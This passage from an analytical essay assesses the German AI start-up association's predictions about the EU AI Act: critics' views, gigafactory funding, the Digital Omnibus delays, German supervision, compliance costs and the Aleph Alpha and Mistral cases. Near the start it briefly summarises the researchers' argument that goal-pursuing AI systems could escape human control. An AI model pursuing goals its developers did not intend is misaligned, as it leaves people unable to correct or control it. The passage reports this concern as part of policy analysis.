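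Some of the best-known researchers in the field take such scenarios seriously, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

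Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave the reasoning a year later in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Companies are trying to build systems that act and pursue goals on their own, but nobody yet knows how to make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. If abilities grow faster than safety research, people could permanently lose control of a system. On this view, lawmakers can't wait for clear evidence of harm, because it might arrive too late to act on.

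Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects these fears. Abbou therefore had serious scientific support, but with experts this divided, he needed to give reasons for his view, not just a dismissive adjective. He also left out the dangers that don't depend on losing control of AI. Recital 110 of the Act mentions help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, which Philipp Hacker had also raised in December. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still want developers to test for these dangers.

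### Harsher critics on both sides

Bitkom had sounded much angrier than the association after the December deal. Rohleder said the EU was tying a regulatory "block" to companies' legs, and that there was still a danger of preventing AI in Europe instead of enabling it (Bitkom 2023). The association welcomed the deal a day later, though it shared Bitkom's main objection to the rules for general-purpose models. The deal had given the association the documentation duties it wanted instead of the self-regulation Bitkom had backed.

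Civil-society groups attacked the law as too weak. On the day of Parliament's vote, German organisations wrote to members of the Bundestag that the law's wide exceptions for police and security agencies would invite more surveillance of public spaces (AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* 2024). Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, had called the deal "a deregulatory regulation" in Social Europe's *The AI Act*. She worried that the new exceptions to the high-risk category would let dangerous systems through. She also thought lower caps on fines for small firms might tempt large companies to hand their riskiest projects to start-ups. Abbou, by contrast, thought the law would probably hurt start-ups.

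EDRi nevertheless reached the same practical conclusion as the association. It called the Act a "missed opportunity" to ban biometric mass surveillance, but thought rejection would be worse because the public would lose the Act's modest transparency and accountability rules without gaining a ban. Member states could still pass stricter bans of their own under the Act. Germany's creative and media industries also urged the government to approve the text, without further restrictions at the expense of artists and media professionals. Support for adoption was broad because each group had a different fear about a second round of negotiations.

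### The money since 2024

The EU has since announced much larger sums. On 30 July 2026, the Commission opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered 10 billion euros of public funding and hoped to attract another 20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Together, the seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres.

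Little of this money was certain. The 10 billion euros include matching funds from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, put the committed amount at about 1 billion euros, a thirtieth of the headline total, and noted that the chips would still be American. Companies were only starting to bid, so the programme had not yet given any start-up a place to train a model.

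Abbou's demand has therefore had no clear effect on small firms' costs or their access to capital, the two things that matter most to them. In 2023 the association asked for an investment plan to accompany the Act, with help for start-ups to meet their first compliance costs and money reserved for European AI companies. Gigafactories mainly help companies that need a lot of computing power, but most of the association's members build on models that others have trained.

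The Commission now largely shares Abbou's view on dependence. In a June 2026 report that McNeil quotes, it expected European businesses and public authorities to "continue to rely on US AI providers" and listed five American companies as the EU's largest cloud providers. But the obstacles McNeil describes are mostly physical and financial. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China, Europe doesn't make many of the components that data centres need, and most private AI investment goes to the United States. A lighter AI Act would have changed little about electricity prices or the lack of European components.

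## Legal uncertainty and costs for German startups

After the Council approved the AI Act on 21 May 2024, Abbou said that its success would ultimately depend on harmonised implementation in all member states, and that differing national interpretations "would only harm our AI ecosystem". In *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024), the KI Bundesverband added that its members now largely knew which rules to expect. It still wanted quick answers on how Germany would organise supervision, how regulatory sandboxes would work, and what technical standards and certificates companies would need.

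In his April article for the Deutsche Aktuarvereinigung, Abbou wrote that the piecemeal and partly inconsistent application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, should be a lesson to everyone involved. He particularly feared that Germany would apply the AI Act more strictly than other countries, which he said would make the Act an economic drag on German AI companies.

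These statements and Abbou's June 2023 warning about costs amount to three predictions: the rules would stay unclear, countries would apply them differently, and compliance would burden small firms most. Each prediction needs a separate test, because a clear rule can still be expensive to follow.

### Late answers on high-risk systems

In practice, much of what the Act requires depends on harmonised standards. For example, the law requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust, and a standard can specify what engineers should measure and document. A company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law.

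Robert Kilian, a member of the association's board, warned at a Bundestag hearing in May 2024 that small firms would face "massive" compliance costs if the standards came too late for them to prepare, since complying without the standards would take a great deal of time and outside advice (Kilian, 2024, *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*). He had a business interest in the subject, as he was also chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems. But he was right about the risk of delay. Late standards were one reason the EU agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

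The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act gave it until February 2026, and Kilian had hoped it would finish sooner. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the guidelines were still a draft in July 2026. This delay probably matters even more than the late standards, because a company needs to know whether its systems are high-risk before it can decide how much to spend on compliance.

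*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives the most detailed account of how companies coped. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had found the December 2023 deal too lenient on AI models, wrote it with Kilian and Costas. The association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society.

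Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. SAP, the German software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones. But many companies did not know what to do next. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, said it was unclear which steps the firm already had to take, which it could postpone, and who would audit it. Tiplu also sells a tool that helps doctors write letters, and Soeder described tenders in which customers wanted a promise that the product met all legal requirements that might apply, "currently and in the future". No supplier can responsibly promise to meet rules that don't exist yet, but a small one may lose the contract if it refuses.

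Some of the complaints were exaggerated. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment technology company Empion, said compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies and described the Act as about a thousand pages long, though it takes up 144 pages in the Official Journal. She also said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion would be ready for them. She said customers were hesitant but the company was still closing deals.

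The civil-society interviewees blamed industry for part of the delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, called it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for companies to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the whole discussion.

Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common those problems are. The researchers chose interviewees to cover a range of views, not to represent all German AI companies, and the association's role may have favoured firms that shared its concerns. But the main finding doesn't depend on the sample, because the delays to the standards and guidelines are publicly documented. Abbou's prediction that important questions would stay open was correct for high-risk systems.

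### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk rules. Abbou called the draft "a first ray of hope" for AI companies in Europe. In the KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), he said the delay met the association's long-standing demand and would give companies time to adopt standards before penalties took effect. Kilian praised the plan to tie the new deadline to the publication of those standards.

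Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. They kept the delay but replaced the part that Kilian had praised with what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls "a fixed timeline". Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but it will arrive even if some standards are not ready.

The amendments to the AI Act became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The timetable is now as follows:

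| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Watermarking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
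| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay spared companies the worst case, having to obey the high-risk rules without any standards to follow. But it penalised firms that had prepared on time. Zerhusen had already complained that companies taking the law seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it. The delay also left the public less protected. Bering told the researchers that under-staffed authorities would be lenient at first anyway, but that a formal delay would prevent them from pursuing even deliberate and very serious violations.

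The Omnibus did not settle what the rules mean. Four days after it entered into force, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said too many questions were still open (Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026)).

### One law and many authorities

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. But each state chooses the authorities that enforce most of it, and those authorities can interpret the same article differently. Abbou had this problem in mind when he mentioned the GDPR, which is also a regulation. The problem would mainly affect high-risk systems, because the Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models.

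Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's bill published by the Bundestag. Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, the Bundestag passed it in June, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, cleared it in July (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-MIG*, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July.

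The law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks. The agency handles complaints, coordinates the other authorities and supervises AI in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. Established regulators keep responsibility for their own sectors, so a bank that uses an AI system for credit checks still deals with BaFin, the financial supervisor. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says this lets companies keep their existing contacts.

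The KI Bundesverband liked most of this but objected to what it called the "16-state problem". State authorities supervise AI used by the public bodies of Germany's 16 states. The association's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) gives members the example of a company that builds an AI system for schools. The company could end up negotiating with 16 authorities about a single product.

In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) raised the objection with the Bundestag in March. He pointed out that state authorities would not have to follow the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance, and that voluntary coordination between Germany's data protection authorities had often failed to prevent differences. He proposed that a lead authority, usually the Bundesnetzagentur, should work out a common interpretation. A state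 authority could depart from it but would have to explain why.

The Bundestag's digital committee added a joint committee of federal and state authorities, a first review of the system within 18 months and a second within three years, according to its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Its amendments did not include Kilian's duty to explain. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, Bitkom also welcomed the law but warned of a patchwork if the states did not work together. The clearest risk so far is differences within Germany, rather than the differences between countries that Abbou had worried about.

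Other member states have organised supervision differently. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in August 2023, before the Act was finished. In May 2024 Kilian expected France and the Netherlands to assign supervision to their data protection authorities. An authority that specialises in privacy could well judge recruitment software differently from one that mostly regulates markets, but these structures don't prove that authorities interpret the Act differently. No authority can enforce the high-risk rules before December 2027, so Abbou's second prediction remains untested for the rules that matter most to it.

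There is little sign yet of the unusual strictness that Abbou feared from Germany. A company's request to test a high-risk system under real conditions is approved automatically if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Slowness seems a more likely problem. The bill provided 43 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur, and Kilian compared this with about 55 staff at AESIA, which has a somewhat narrower remit and a much smaller AI industry to supervise. The comparison is imperfect because BaFin and other German authorities share the work, but it gives some reason to doubt that start-ups will get quick answers.

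### What compliance might cost

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so any figure for the cost of following them is a forecast. Some companies have already spent money preparing for them, while details were still missing.

The best-known figures come from the Commission's April 2021 proposal. For a typical high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros and verification another 3,000 to 7,500 euros, or roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. It drew on a study by two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. They broke the draft law into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by average wages. They did not observe companies doing the work, and lawmakers later changed many of the requirements.

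The same study estimated a much higher cost for a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply. A company starting from nothing would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,400 euros a year to maintain it. Because the cost is largely fixed, a company with 20 high-risk systems could spread the set-up cost over all of them, at about 10,000 to 16,500 euros each. A start-up with one product would have to recover the whole sum from that product, and the procedures might cost more than the product is worth.

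These figures support the claim that small firms would bear a proportionally heavier burden, but they are probably too high for companies in strictly regulated sectors. The online bank N26 told the Bertelsmann researchers that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 per cent with existing German rules on risk management in banks. N26 was complaining about duplicate paperwork, but the overlap also suggests that the bank already does most of the substantive work. A start-up selling recruitment software is less likely to have such procedures.

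Hacker similarly argued in his January 2024 *Comments on the Final Trilogue Version of the AI Act* that compliance costs matter little to the builders of the most capable models but are a real hurdle for small firms in high-risk fields. Abbou warned about costs in June 2023 on behalf of European model developers, but the argument is much stronger for start-ups that sell high-risk applications.

The number of firms this affects is also disputed. Kilian told the Bundestag in March that 20 to 40 per cent of the AI systems companies use could be high-risk, well above the Commission's original estimate of 5 to 15 per cent. Kilian cited, among other sources, a 2022 survey by the association and a 2023 study by appliedAI. Both came out before lawmakers had finished the text, including the final form of the exception for systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission was late in delivering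 the guidelines that should help settle the question.

### Relief for small companies

Under the Act, small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation and pay lower fees for conformity assessments. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, generally free of charge. The EU defines these firms as those with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to 50 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 43 million.

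The limit on fines is the most generous measure. For most violations, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of 5 million euros could therefore be fined at most 150,000 euros. According to Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a small firm.

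A lower fine does not help a company that intends to follow the rules. As Kilian told the Bundestag, small providers must meet the same substantive requirements as large ones. The simplified form saves them some writing, but they still have to test their systems and manage the risks.

Sandboxes could help more, because a start-up can ask the authority how the rules apply before it finishes its product. But member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open one, a year later than originally planned (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026)). Kilian doubted in 2024 that sandboxes would be decisive for successful start-ups. Some companies fear that taking part would draw the regulator's attention too early, and they remain liable for any harm their tests cause to others. Kilian wanted a separate team to run the sandbox and suggested judging it by how many companies completed the programme. Until the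 German sandbox opens, small firms can use the Bundesnetzagentur's AI Service Desk, which offers guidance and an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level.

### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Aleph Alpha and Mistral were the two companies most closely associated with the campaign against model rules. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose language models and concentrated on software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that September that having a European language model was not enough of a business. Mistral kept building models, and in September 2025 it raised 1.7 billion euros at a valuation of 11.7 billion euros in a round led by ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines.

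The cases of Aleph Alpha and Mistral are poor evidence of whether the AI Act harms startups. Aleph Alpha changed course almost a year before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and Mistral raised its money a month after they did, far too soon to show their effect. Investors may have reacted to the rules in advance, but both companies faced the same law, so it can't explain why one moved away from large models and the other attracted billions. Access to capital and computing power, and the quality of their models, are more plausible reasons.

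Neither company's experience is much evidence about start-ups that sell high-risk applications, for which the cost warning is strongest. The most expensive duties for those firms will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.
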